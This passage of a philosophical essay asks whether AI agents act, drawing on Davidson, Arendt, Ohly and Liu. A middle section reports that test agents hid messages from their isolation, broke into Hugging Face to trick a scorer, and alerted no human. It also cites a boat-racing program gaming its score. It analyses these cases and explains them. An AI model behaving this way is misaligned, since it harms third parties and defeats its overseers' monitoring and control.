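This is hard to fault as an account of responsibility, because it directs attention to the people who decided what the software was for. But it supports the replay argument less than it seems to. A nurse who follows a hospital's policy of erring on the side of caution didn't set the policy either, and nobody doubts that she acts, though she has other ends of her own and the software may have none. A boat-racing program drove in circles to score points when its designers wanted it to finish the race, so the goal that best explains the circling isn't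 one that any human held. Popa could reply that the designers built in the goal "score points". But then a "human goal" is whatever people's choices happened to produce, even if nobody was aiming at it.

### Whether a timer changes anything

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, concedes that most publicly available language models conspicuously lack spontaneous behaviour. She attributes this to companies having built them to answer requests, not to the nature of machines. In animals, the ability to start things came before the ability to reason about them, because an animal has to look for food long before it can think complicated thoughts. Language models can reason at length without starting anything. Sekatskaya concludes that the connection between the two abilities is an accident of evolution. In her view, a system that persists over time and begins its own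 sequences of steps towards long-term objectives would meet the requirement for autonomous action.

An AI model waits for a prompt because it was designed to, and that design is easy to change. A few lines of code that send the model the prompt "what now?" every minute would keep it going indefinitely. It is hard to believe that those few lines could turn something that doesn't act into something that does. This mostly counts against the argument that machines don't act because a person has to start them, since if adding the lines makes no difference to whether a model acts, their absence doesn't prove that it can't.

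Agents that run on timers and standing instructions are already common. Sich (2026), in *The “Machine” That Acts & the “Soul” That Does Not*, describes one that works through the night on a training program. It edits the code, runs a five-minute experiment, checks whether the result improved, keeps or undoes the change, and repeats. Sich, a physicist, grants that such an agent appears to be trying, but thinks engineers use human words because their technical vocabulary is inadequate. One of his examples is an agent program whose documentation includes a file called HEARTBEAT.md.

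Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a schedule activates a system from outside, just as a request does. Proactive agency, as he calls it, requires the system to weigh what it observes against its standing commitments and decide what, if anything, should happen now. He imagines a personal assistant that picks up a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, but the messages would take priority if they said a child was on the way to hospital, so no timer could fix the order in advance.

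A timer by itself changes little. An agent that a timer wakes at seven may check its surroundings and do nothing, whereas an alarm clock set for seven rings. A standing instruction changes more, because it leaves open when to do anything. "Keep the website up" specifies neither a time nor a step, so the agent's processing of the error log determined whether a repair was needed that night.

Ferreira also disagrees with Popa about where goals come from. In his scheme, a program that plays games against itself counts as autonomous even though people gave it its goal. An assistant counts as delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning that they authorised it to act for them and can withdraw that authorisation. His paper is purely theoretical, and the scheme is partly a choice of definitions. But it separates two facts about the seed shop that are easy to confuse: the owner set the goal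 at eleven, and could have called the agent off at any time until morning.

### How far a person's act reaches

Perhaps the owner's own act extended as far as the letter. Donald Davidson's "Agency" (1971) is the classic account of how this could happen. Davidson holds that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. Someone who deliberately spills a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, is the agent of spilling the coffee because they meant to spill what was in the cup, even though they didn't mean to spill coffee. When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, Davidson counts moving her hand, emptying the vial and killing him as one action, described by more and more of its effects. That action consists only of moving her body, and the rest follows from the movement through natural causes.

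Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, and Davidson thought it was a mark of agency. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say the batter broke the window, not that the bat did.

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a difficulty in "The Time of a Killing", published the same year. Suppose a man shoots someone on Monday and the victim dies on Tuesday. If the shooting is the killing, he has killed the victim by Monday night, while the victim is still alive. Thomson therefore denied that the shooting and the killing are the same act. In *Acts and Other Events* (1977), she treated the killing as a larger event that includes both the shooting and the death. Davidson's defenders reply that Monday's act was already the killing, though nobody could truthfully call it that until the victim died.

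The owner started the agent at eleven, and the letter went out at about three. If Davidson is right, whatever the owner did was over at eleven, before the checkout page failed. If Thomson is right, the owner's act may have lasted until the letter arrived, with the owner asleep for most of it. Thomson's view suits the replay argument better, because it allows a human act to be under way while the agent works. But unlike a bullet, the agent tried one repair, found that it hadn't worked, and tried another. Even if the owner's act lasted all night, the agent may have been acting too.

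A trap is the easiest case. Edward and Bertha Briney wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it shot a trespasser in the leg while they were elsewhere. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against them in 1971. The Brineys alone had decided, beforehand, what would happen to anyone who opened that door.

With an autopilot, the person specifies less of what the machine will do. A pilot who sets a heading intends the aircraft to stay on course whatever the wind does, so holding course through a gust is the pilot's doing, even though the pilot can't know which gusts will come and doesn't intend any particular correction. Much of the agent's work that night was similar. The owner wanted the shop to stay up whatever went wrong, and it would be fair to say the owner kept it running overnight.

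The letter fits less well, particularly if it did nothing for the shop. The accordion effect lets us say that the owner unknowingly alerted the maintainer, but not that the owner wrote to the maintainer. A person can alert someone by any means, but writing is a particular way of producing a result. A politician who hires a ghostwriter, for example, brings a memoir into existence without writing it. The accordion effect therefore doesn't give the letter a human writer. It doesn't follow that the agent wrote it in the full sense, since wind can leave marks in sand that look like words.

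### What breaks the chain

Lawyers have long had to decide which outcomes count as a person's doing. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give the example of a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. He has burned down the forest if an ordinary breeze carries the fire to the trees, but if the fire is dying and a second man pours petrol on it, the second man has burned it down. A later act breaks the chain of causation when it is free, deliberate and informed, which excludes the acts of small children and of people under threat. An extraordinary coincidence can also break the chain. If someone knocks a man to the ground and a tree happens to fall on him there and kill him, the attacker caused the bruises but not the death.

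An AI agent might take a step that nobody foresaw. To break the chain as the petrol does, the step would have to be a free, deliberate and informed act, and whether a machine can perform one is the question in dispute. But the step might instead break the chain as the tree does, and a tree isn't an agent. So a court could excuse the owner because the step was unforeseeable, without implying that the machine acted. Holding the owner liable wouldn't imply that the machine didn't act, since employers regularly pay for what their employees do at work.

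Matthew Scherer suggested in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that what happens to a learning system after it leaves its designers could count as a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. California has since barred the simplest version of this defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. Legislators can bar that defence to protect victims without taking a view on machine agency.

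Calderonio argues that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, its commander chose to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Pressing the start button, he writes, contains "the last relevant will" behind the harm. This is a good reason to blame the commander, but it doesn't show that the weapon didn't act, because calling the commander's will the last one assumes that the weapon has none.

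### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Without being asked to, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and some 700 of those went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

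The main message board began much as the seed-shop letter did. After hours of work, an agent concluded that its exercise was impossible and left a note asking the others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. They later divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive for the break-in was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing exercises they couldn't solve. The researchers had AI systems classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, with many showing several motives. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most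 of the analysis, was also one of the two models that took part in the break-in.

The agents also reasoned from a false belief. They had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for how they got the answers. OpenAI's scorer did neither. The attack therefore makes sense only given what the agents believed, much as we explain a person's wasted journey by the appointment they thought they had.

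Many agents recorded that the break-in was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but no agent alerted a human.

On the scale of initiative, OpenAI's staff started the agents and set the exercises. The agents chose the means and most of the sub-goals, including some that conflicted with their instructions. It is less clear whether any of them had a further goal. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, to give the others information. This is hard to reconcile with Popa's claim that a system's own goals are sub-goals of its design, if the design was for each agent to pass its own exercise. However, an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had trained to collaborate in certain cases. Some of the sacrifices were also small, because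 the agents making them had already given up on passing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This wording is common in the industry and doesn't settle whether the models acted. OpenAI also couldn't easily compare the break-in to Hart and Honoré's falling tree, because it had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

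### Three explanations and how to test them

The simplest explanation is that the agents took the initiative in choosing their means. People gave them exercises to pass, and when the permitted way was closed, the agents looked for another. This explains most of what they did, but not why they gave help when it put them at a disadvantage.

A second explanation is that training had made the agents pursue high scores, or whatever had previously led to them. According to CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI*, the company says the behaviour first emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. If agents exchanged notes during training and scored better as a result, training would have made exchanging notes more likely. This could also explain the helpfulness, provided that helping had raised scores on average.

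Or the agents may have been imitating people. In their messages, they wrote about altruism, honouring commitments and "permadeath", a word from computer games. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the events so close to old predictions about AI that readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risks, would have dismissed them as fiction that was "too on the nose" (thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). Language models learn from text of that kind, though he doesn't suggest that the agents were copying it.

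The details of the message board support this explanation. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the later one knowing of the earlier. One would predict this if both had learned from the same human writing how people cope with a crowded noticeboard, though it also looks like invention. About 95 per cent of the agents also ran on the same model, which makes such similarities more likely.

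These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If the agents were after marks, telling them that nobody will score the exercise should stop most of the cheating. If they were playing out a familiar story, the cheating should continue as long as the scene looks the same, and should weaken in a model trained without such stories. Testing a version of the model from before scored practice would also help, because any similar behaviour in it must have come from text. If the agents were only looking for some way to do the job, many should stop cheating once they have an accepted way to report that an exercise is impossible.

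Training records could help to separate these explanations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the behaviour's origins in training, and they couldn't run the main model involved. The contents of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* show that the company's remedies cover both the learning from text and the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't seem to be assuming a single cause.

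Someone with access to the model could test the agent that stayed out by restoring the text it was working from just before it declined, and running it from there a hundred times. If it declines nearly every time, something in that text, together with its training, led it to refuse where hundreds of others went ahead. If it declines only once or twice, the refusal was mostly luck, and Keshet's objection that a random draw is not a choice would apply to the one agent that seemed to have chosen correctly.

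## Arendt's account of action as beginning something new

Suppose someone did a hundred reruns of the agent that stayed out of the Hugging Face break-in, and it declined every time. Its refusal would no longer look like luck, but it would be regular and predictable. Hannah Arendt, the main source of the premise that action begins something new, called such conduct behaviour and contrasted it with action. A refusal that happened once in a hundred runs wouldn't satisfy her either, because she thought an action must be done by somebody as well as be unexpected.

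### Labour, work and action

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) divides active life into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking, keeps bodies alive and has to be done repeatedly. Work produces lasting things, such as tables and houses, which together make up a world that outlives its makers. Action goes on between people without things as intermediaries, as when they found a state or make each other a promise. In her view, a slaveholder who never labours and a parasite who never makes anything useful still lead human lives, however unjust, but someone who gave up speech and action entirely would not.

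Action depends on what Arendt calls plurality. People are alike enough to understand each other, but nobody is the same as anyone else who has ever lived or will live. If humans were endless reproductions of one model, she writes, action would be an unnecessary luxury, because what was true of one would be true of all. (She was not thinking of software, but companies now do run thousands of copies of one model.)

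The other condition is natality, the capacity people have from birth to begin something new. Each birth brings somebody new into the world, and Arendt describes speaking and acting as a second birth, in which people take up the fact of having been born. In her account, everything people touch, including the machines they build, still becomes a condition of their lives, but such conditions never determine people absolutely.

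People who act in this way begin something nobody could have expected from earlier events. Arendt says it happens "against the overwhelming odds of statistical laws". She distrusted the social sciences of her day because they looked for regularities in large populations, where rare deeds appear only as deviations from the average. A language model learns which words usually follow which, so most of its output fits her description of behaviour rather well.

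However, improbability alone doesn't make something an action. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its text less probable, but nobody would say that the model then acts more. For Arendt, action also requires somebody who can begin things. She takes this idea from Augustine, who used *principium* for the beginning of the world and *initium* for the beginning that came with the first human being, who could begin things in turn.

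This premise requires an actor to do more than add something new. A Go move that no human had played before, or a proof of an open conjecture, counts against the claim that machines only replay what people did. Neither would satisfy Arendt, who would still ask who had begun something by making the move or writing the proof.

### Who is speaking

Arendt distinguishes *who* someone is from *what* they are. What someone is includes their talents, faults and profession, all of which other people can share. Who they are appears in their words and deeds, usually more clearly to others than to themselves. She compares it to the daimon of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a person's shoulder, so that only the people facing them can see it. Anyone who tries to describe who someone is ends up listing qualities, and only the person's life story conveys it. Arendt thinks we know much better who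 Socrates was than who Aristotle was, even though Socrates wrote nothing and we have Aristotle's opinions at length.

For Arendt, action requires speech, because speech is how the doer claims and explains the deed. Without it, she writes, there would be no actors, only "performing robots" whose achievements nobody could understand. Today's AI systems do speak. The seed-shop agent, for example, could have told the maintainer what it had done to the postage software and why, and answered questions about it. So it isn't the mute kind of robot Arendt had in mind, but she also requires that speech reveal a particular person.

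Levine, in *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial*, applies Arendt's ideas to chatbots and concludes that we can attend to their words but not to a speaker. Levine contrasts them with the newsreader Walter Cronkite, who was not physically in anyone's living room in 1970 but was a real man whom viewers could judge. In Levine's view, a language model's answer reflects no particular perspective and comes from no body that could suffer. The point about perspective is close to Arendt's own, but the one about suffering adds a condition about experience, and someone could accept Arendt's account of speech without it.

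Arendt's remarks about the theatre suggest another way to describe a chatbot. She thought that a "who" is so bound up with living speech and action that art can convey it only by repeating them, as actors do on a stage. But an actor who plays Antigone shows us who Antigone is and very little about the actor. If a language model's first-person sentences are like this, they may be full of human character without revealing anyone who is speaking now. This is the most persuasive form of the replay argument, but it fits a chatbot writing a love poem better than an agent reporting on a server it has just restarted, since the agent's "I restored the older version" refers to what the agent itself did.

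### Deeds that nobody can undo

Arendt says people act within a "web of human relationships", among others who have plans of their own, so an action hardly ever achieves exactly what the doer intended. A carpenter can break up a bad table and start again, but nobody can take back a deed once others have responded to it, and its consequences may continue for as long as there are people. She therefore says that a person begins their own life story and is its hero, but isn't its author.

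She names two remedies, both of them actions. Forgiveness releases people from what they did without knowing where it would lead. Unlike revenge, which is a predictable reaction, forgiveness is something new that the injured person begins. Promises make a small part of the future reliable. Both require other people, since nobody can forgive themselves or be bound by a promise made only to themselves.

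The letter to the maintainer easily meets the conditions about consequences. The maintainer might withdraw the faulty update for everybody, which would rescue some shops and break others, and nobody could then undo that. But nobody can foresee or undo the consequences of a landslide either, so the remedies are a better test. One remedy is forgiveness, and Arendt says that we forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it. If the letter had been wrong and had wasted a day of the maintainer's time, the maintainer could forgive the owner for leaving the agent unsupervised, but would probably just stop being annoyed with the agent, as people do with a printer.

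The idea that a machine could make promises is harder to dismiss. Suppose the letter had ended with an offer to test the maintainer's correction the next day, and the owner had shut the agent down before it could. Few people would accuse the agent of breaking its promise, though they might well expect the owner to keep it or apologise. One reason is that such agents run only briefly. An agent that corresponded with the same maintainers for ten years and did what it had offered to do might become capable of breaking a promise. On Arendt's account, other people must confirm that the one who fulfils a promise is the one who made it, so whether a machine can promise depends partly on how people treat it.

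### Building AI as an action

Many people saw the first satellite as a step towards escaping the earth, and Arendt's prologue presents automation as a comparable threat, because it would free labourers from the only activity they still knew. She regarded the "giant computers" of the 1950s as improved labour power. They broke each operation down into its simplest steps, doing multiplication as repeated addition, and surpassed people only in speed. She took this to show that Thomas Hobbes was wrong to regard reckoning with consequences as the highest human capacity. Her description was fair for computers that carried out steps people had written down, but it is less accurate for systems that have learned from examples and from their own attempts.

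Arendt's idea of "acting into nature" is more useful for thinking about AI. Scientists once observed natural processes or copied them. By her time, they were starting processes that would never have occurred on earth without them, such as those in a nuclear bomb. Arendt concludes that the capacity to act made this possible more than the capacity to reason did, since the scientists were beginning something with an uncertain outcome. She quotes the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who said he was doing basic research when he had no idea what he was doing. Acting into nature worried her because the remedies for action, forgiving and promising, work only between people.

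Training a large model is more like this than like carpentry. A carpenter has an image of the table before starting, and the job is over when the table is finished. AI developers choose the text, the network and the scoring, start the process, and then test the result to find out what it can do. Levine quotes Pope Leo's remark in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Arendt likewise defines natural things as those that grow by themselves into whatever they become. If the comparison holds, building AI is itself a human action, and the seed-shop letter is one of its remote consequences.

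A defender of the replay argument might welcome this conclusion because it traces everything the machine does to human action. It also replaces the scattered people who wrote the training text with an identifiable group who did begin something. But they began a process they could neither predict nor fully control, so it does not replay anything they did. Arendt says that people who act become guilty of consequences they never intended, without having authored the outcome. Under her account, AI developers are answerable for the letter even though they did not write it.

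### Whether a language model can join an opinion

Ohly, a theologian in Frankfurt, uses Arendt's categories to argue that language models cannot act. He begins by arguing that nobody decides alone to hold an opinion in common with others. People already agree with the others by the time they join them, and give their reasons for joining afterwards. Language models take no part in this, he argues. His evidence is that ChatGPT, when asked to take a position, summarises the opposing views and ends with a balanced conclusion that readers on either side can accept.

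Ohly gives no transcripts and doesn't say which version he used, so his evidence is only an impression of how ChatGPT wrote in 2024. It is out of date as a description of AI systems in general. In the July 2026 break-in, one agent stayed out and another went on because its peers did, so both took positions on what to do. These cases don't show how today's chatbots answer political questions. Finding that out would need a new test, and even perfect balance in it could reflect company policy rather than a lack of opinions, just as a newsreader can have opinions and still be neutral on air.

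But Ohly's conclusion doesn't really depend on this evidence. He also mentions Delphi, a model that takes a clear side, and says it reaches its verdicts by calculation, not negotiation. If balanced answers show that a model has no opinion, and decisive answers show only that it calculates, then nothing a model wrote could be evidence that it has opinions. His claim that models lack opinions therefore rests on a claim about how they produce their answers.

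### Whether a beginning has to break a causal chain

That claim is that a language model cannot break out of existing causal chains to start something new, because whatever seems new in its output is an immediate effect of its data and program. "Immediate" is wrong for the seed-shop agent, whose letter also depended on an error log and on a repair that had failed. Ohly could drop the word, since a long causal chain is still a causal chain. But then his objection works only if people do break such chains when they act, and he doesn't show that they do. He says that people's prior understanding does not determine whom they agree with, which is the very thing that needs showing. (People are products of their past too, and that reply needs a discussion of its own.)

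Ohly finds the idea of interrupting causal chains in another of Arendt's books, *On Revolution*. *The Human Condition* also allows a more modest reading. One of her examples of a startling beginning is the origin of life from inorganic matter, and biologists don't think that life began by suspending the laws of chemistry. It was a beginning because nothing in the lifeless world would have led anyone to expect it.

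The Hannah Arendt Center's essay *What Would an Arendtian Naturalism Look Like* (2024) takes the same passage to mean that the capacity to start something new is already present in nature, even in inorganic matter. That probably goes too far, because Arendt says just beforehand that the principle of beginning came into the world with human beings. But if a beginning can have causes, then having causes doesn't rule out a model's output as a beginning.

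Ohly also argues that the output isn't truly new because it doesn't arise in a community of people who recognise each other as free. This reason is more faithful to Arendt, who did not think novelty was enough without a "who" behind it. It also means that the causal chains are not what really prevents the output from being new.

### One model with many profiles

Ohly's best argument is about what could count as the "who" in a text generator. People distinguish themselves from others when they speak, he says, whereas a text generator is meant to write as much like a human as possible. With regular use, it develops a profile suited to its user, so the same model has different profiles for different users. The model therefore differs from itself rather than from others, and none of its profiles is the model.

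This argument assumes that any actor must be the model, but a model's weights do nothing until a program runs them. A more plausible candidate is a particular run, with its own task, notes and correspondence. By three in the morning, the seed-shop agent had read a log that no other run had read and tried a repair that no other run had tried. Sharing its weights with many other agents does not make them all one actor, just as sharing genes does not make identical twins one person.

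Ohly replies that the profiles are external constructions, which adapt to users and which a complete list of properties would fully describe. They have a "what" but no "who". He concedes that children also adapt to the people around them, but says that a child can do so as an individual only because it is one from the very beginning. He says this follows logically from what personal individuality is and is not a psychological finding. If so, the claim can't count as evidence that machines lack individuality. Ohly has defined individuality as something that no process could produce, and a reader who thinks that children *become* individuals has no reason to accept that definition.

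He also says it makes no difference whether a model is addressing itself or another model. A model does process its input the same way in both cases. But the agents on the message board in July had different exercises and had found out different things, so they could learn things from each other's messages that they could not have learned by talking to themselves. That made them distinct sources of information, but Arendt means much more than this by uniqueness.

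Ohly could have made a better version of his argument. An operator could save the seed-shop agent's notes and weights at three o'clock and start a hundred identical copies from them, each with an equal claim to be the agent that had been running since eleven. No human twin has been in that position. Arendt says of each newcomer that nobody was there before, which is hard to say of one of these copies.

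### A population that never starts from nothing

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, centres an argument about what machines lack on the fact that they can be copied and restored. Liu distinguishes three layers of an agent's relation to time: how far ahead it looks (horizon), whether its acts are final once performed (irreversibility), and whether a population renews itself by death and birth or by replacement (succession and natality).

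According to Liu, machines have a horizon, which their designers can adjust. They lack irreversibility by default, because an operator can save a system's state and return to it. One machine succeeds another only by replacing it. A child arrives ignorant and must learn everything again, and in doing so may take the culture in a new direction. A new model, Liu writes, inherits what its predecessor accumulated. He calls this "anti-natal", with reference to Arendt. The term is accurate when developers make a new model by training an old one further. But developers also start models from random weights, and such a model begins knowing nothing, though it then learns from much the same text as the last one.

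The paper presents a research design and reports results, most of which come from small simulations with simple reinforcement learners. In one simulation, populations had to find a hidden string of binary digits. When a member died, its skill was either copied to its successor or lost, except for what it had put into a shared record. Individuals scored about the same in both populations, 0.93 with copying and 0.92 with loss. Liu then gave the shared records to complete beginners. They scored 0.93 with the record from the population that lost skills and 0.50, no better than guessing, with the record from the copying population.

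The contrast is less remarkable than it sounds, because Liu set up the simulation so that members of the copying population never put anything into the record. He acknowledges that the difference is built in. In a further experiment, members could evolve the habit of recording what they knew, though doing so harmed them somewhat. Death mostly did not produce the habit. A weak advantage appeared at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one.

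Liu also compared the simulated family trees with real ones. With copying, the correlation between a parent's status and a child's was about 1.0, compared with about 0.39 among European nobles and 0.05 between mathematicians and their doctoral students. This suggests that copying preserves rank more faithfully than the European nobility did, though Liu says many different mechanisms could produce such figures.

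Liu's most relevant result for the replay premise comes from a real language model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. When the model knew how many rounds there would be, it cooperated at first and betrayed its partner near the end, as human players also tend to do. The size of this effect was 0.89, but it fell to exactly zero when Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels. He infers that the model had recognised a famous game and followed a script for it.

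The replay argument depends on evidence like this, which separates reproducing a familiar pattern from working out what to do. But the evidence comes from only three repetitions with one model, in a game that people have written about extensively. The same model cooperated fully whether the chance of another round was 50 or 90 per cent, so it isn't clear that it was considering future rounds at all. That weakens Liu's claim that machines have a horizon.

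### Restoring the agent does not undo the letter

Liu tested the effect of irreversibility with a trust game in which one player invests and the other can honour a commitment or exploit the investor. When moves were final, the simulated players learned to make commitments and keep them, and investment reached about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. When players could take moves back, investment fell to about 0.05. Liu concludes that agents with reversible actions cannot promise.

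That is true of the simulation, where going back undid the move itself, but restoring an AI agent undoes much less. If the owner of the seed shop returned the agent to its state at half past two, the maintainer would still have the letter, even though the agent's notes no longer contained it. If OpenAI had deleted every agent involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, the break-in would still have happened. An agent that works only inside a simulation may take only reversible actions, but an agent with an email account can take actions that are irreversible.

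Arendt located a deed's irreversibility in its consequences among other people, not in the doer's memory. By that standard, the agent's letter is as irreversible as one from the owner. If a man insulted his sister and doctors could then return his brain to its state of the day before, he would no longer know about the insult, but she would, and nobody would deny that he had insulted her. So the fact that a system can be reset this way doesn't show that it can't act.

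It matters more for what comes after an act. The restored man could apologise only on the basis of what others told him. An agent is a poor party to a promise if its owner can erase its notes at any time, unless someone else guarantees that the promise will survive. Liu goes further and argues that the prospect of ending has no force for a system that an outside party can keep from ending.

In another simulation, Liu's learners watched others die and leave provisions for their successors. They learned the pattern about equally well whether or not they could escape death by being copied. Those that couldn't escape then made a sacrifice to leave provisions of their own about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those that could. The experimenter had determined what the learners stood to gain or lose, so this may show only that they responded to different incentives.

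### If the word is too narrow

Much of what people do is not action in Arendt's sense. A carpenter making a chair is working, and a cook is labouring. Soldiers in a modern war use violence to achieve objectives without revealing who they are. She also excludes people who do good in secret and criminals who hide, since neither can show themselves. Ohly adds that members of parliament act when they negotiate how to spend taxes, but distributing the money is not action. Ohly also says that a shopper who pays a human cashier takes part in an exchange of recognition between free people, while one who uses a self-service till only makes a payment.

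If the owner of the seed shop had stayed up and repaired the website by hand, Arendt could have classed most of what the owner did that night as work rather than action. We would still say that the owner repaired the website, and no one would credit the repair to whoever wrote the owner's old programming manuals. An AI agent that doesn't act in Arendt's sense would therefore be like a carpenter or a cook at work. The replay argument is meant to show that an AI agent is more like a flood or a volcano, and for that it needs a broader sense of "action" than hers.

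Arendt's defenders can answer that she also recognised a broader sense of action. She says that all human activities contain an element of action, in the sense of initiative, because all of them are rooted in natality. The carpenter therefore begins something even when making a chair. But if taking the initiative is enough, a letter that nobody asked for is a good candidate for action. Excluding it because the agent was never born would settle the matter by definition. It would also fit badly with the sentence from Augustine on which Arendt relies, in which the first beginner is the first man, who was created and not born.

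Others have extended Arendt's own categories. *Labor as Action* argues that societies running on fossil fuels have acquired a capacity to act through labouring, similar to scientists' capacity to act into nature. This agency would not reveal any particular person, since no single factory worker or commuter began to change the climate. Anyone who accepts this extension has given up the requirement that action reveal a particular person, which is the condition that counts most heavily against machines.

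Ohly has a practical reason for defining action narrowly. He fears that people who think of machines as actors will let them occupy the space where citizens decide things together. In one of his examples, an AI correctly predicts that a voter will regret her choice in eight months, so she isn't allowed to vote today. He is right that this would destroy her political freedom. But she would lose just as much freedom if a human official who was good at forecasting took away her ballot, so the warning doesn't depend on whether the machine acts.

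One could reasonably hold to Arendt's full standard, which requires a unique person who appears among equals, and say that no current AI agent meets it. That position does not depend on the premises about storage and replay. AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games, and it would fail her standard just as a model trained on human writing would.

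## What other theories of agency require of an actor

Arendt's standard excludes most of what carpenters, cooks and shopkeepers do. Philosophers of action usually want an account that includes such people, and others have proposed accounts that include bacteria or software. The storage premise of the replay argument is only about the actor's past, so it matters whether an account's condition concerns how the actor came to be as it is or how it works while acting.

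Two systems make the accounts easier to compare. The first is a chatbot. The seed-shop owner asks it whether five-year-old tomato seeds will still germinate, and it answers that many should and suggests testing ten on damp paper. The second is the agent that kept the shop running and wrote to the maintainer. We assume that its reinforcement learning included long repair exercises, each scored at the end.

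### Behaviour that reasons cause

The modern causal theory of action comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. For example, a cook adds sage to a stew because she wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. Davidson called such attitudes "pro attitudes", a term that includes desires, moral views, passing whims and economic prejudices.

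Davidson concluded that a reason has to cause the behaviour it explains, because someone can have a reason and behave accordingly without acting for that reason. Suppose a man wants to annoy his neighbour and believes that mowing the lawn at seven will do so, but mows then only because he has a train to catch at nine. He has a spiteful reason to mow at seven, but it isn't why he does. Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

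Davidson later showed that even causation by a belief and a desire isn't enough to make a movement intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. If this thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, his belief and desire have caused the movement that rids him of the weight, but he hasn't let go intentionally. The attitudes must cause the behaviour "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

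This condition requires the beliefs and desires to be at work when the actor acts, but they can have come from anywhere. Davidson thought that people are free to do something if the right attitudes would lead them to do it, and that it normally doesn't matter whether they can have those attitudes.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition of an agent, which requires states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two don't match. Dai finds it reasonable to say that a capable language model qualifies, because its weights and its processing of the current text represent the world, while the prompt and its later training supply the motivation. But Dai thinks such definitions are of little use in ethics, and contrasts them with a "volitional" view that requires active decisions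 in line with inner desires, a requirement no AI system meets.

The seed-shop agent largely meets List and Pettit's standard, because it kept intervening until the shop was up. One could test whether its representation of the fault affected its actions by changing the cause recorded in the log to a full disk. If the agent then cleared the disk and left the postage software alone, the representation would have influenced what it did. The chatbot would pass a weaker version of this test, since its advice should change if the owner mentions that the seeds got wet. But it can only respond to a mismatch by writing another sentence.

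Even the climber example has a counterpart in software. Suppose the agent had filled its notes with pages about how important it was to get the shop working again, until the notes used up the server's memory and the server restarted, which happened to fix the fault. The agent's "desire" to get the shop working would have caused the shop to work again, but the agent wouldn't have repaired it. The causal theory therefore applies to software fairly easily, provided the software's states count as beliefs and desires.

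### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Davidson explains action by combining an inner element with an outer one. The German article *Über das Problem des Handelns* ("On the Problem of Action", 2013) objects that this treats a person's own view of what they are doing as separable from the action itself. It defends a tradition that descends from Aristotle and whose best-known modern work is Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

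According to Anscombe, behaviour is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" asks for the person's reason for acting. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump contaminated water, pumps the water to fill the tank of a house, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. The question would still apply if he answered "No particular reason." But if the pump handle is beating out the rhythm of a tune and he hasn't noticed, the question doesn't apply to his beating out the rhythm.

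Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the detective's record both say butter but the man has picked up margarine, the man has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made one in the record.

The agent used its instruction as the shopper uses his list. When the shop was down, it changed the shop, whereas a detective would have changed the record. We can also ask why the agent did what it did that night. It opened the log to find the fault, and it looked for the fault to get the checkout working. The answer is uncertain only for the letter, which has two possible purposes.

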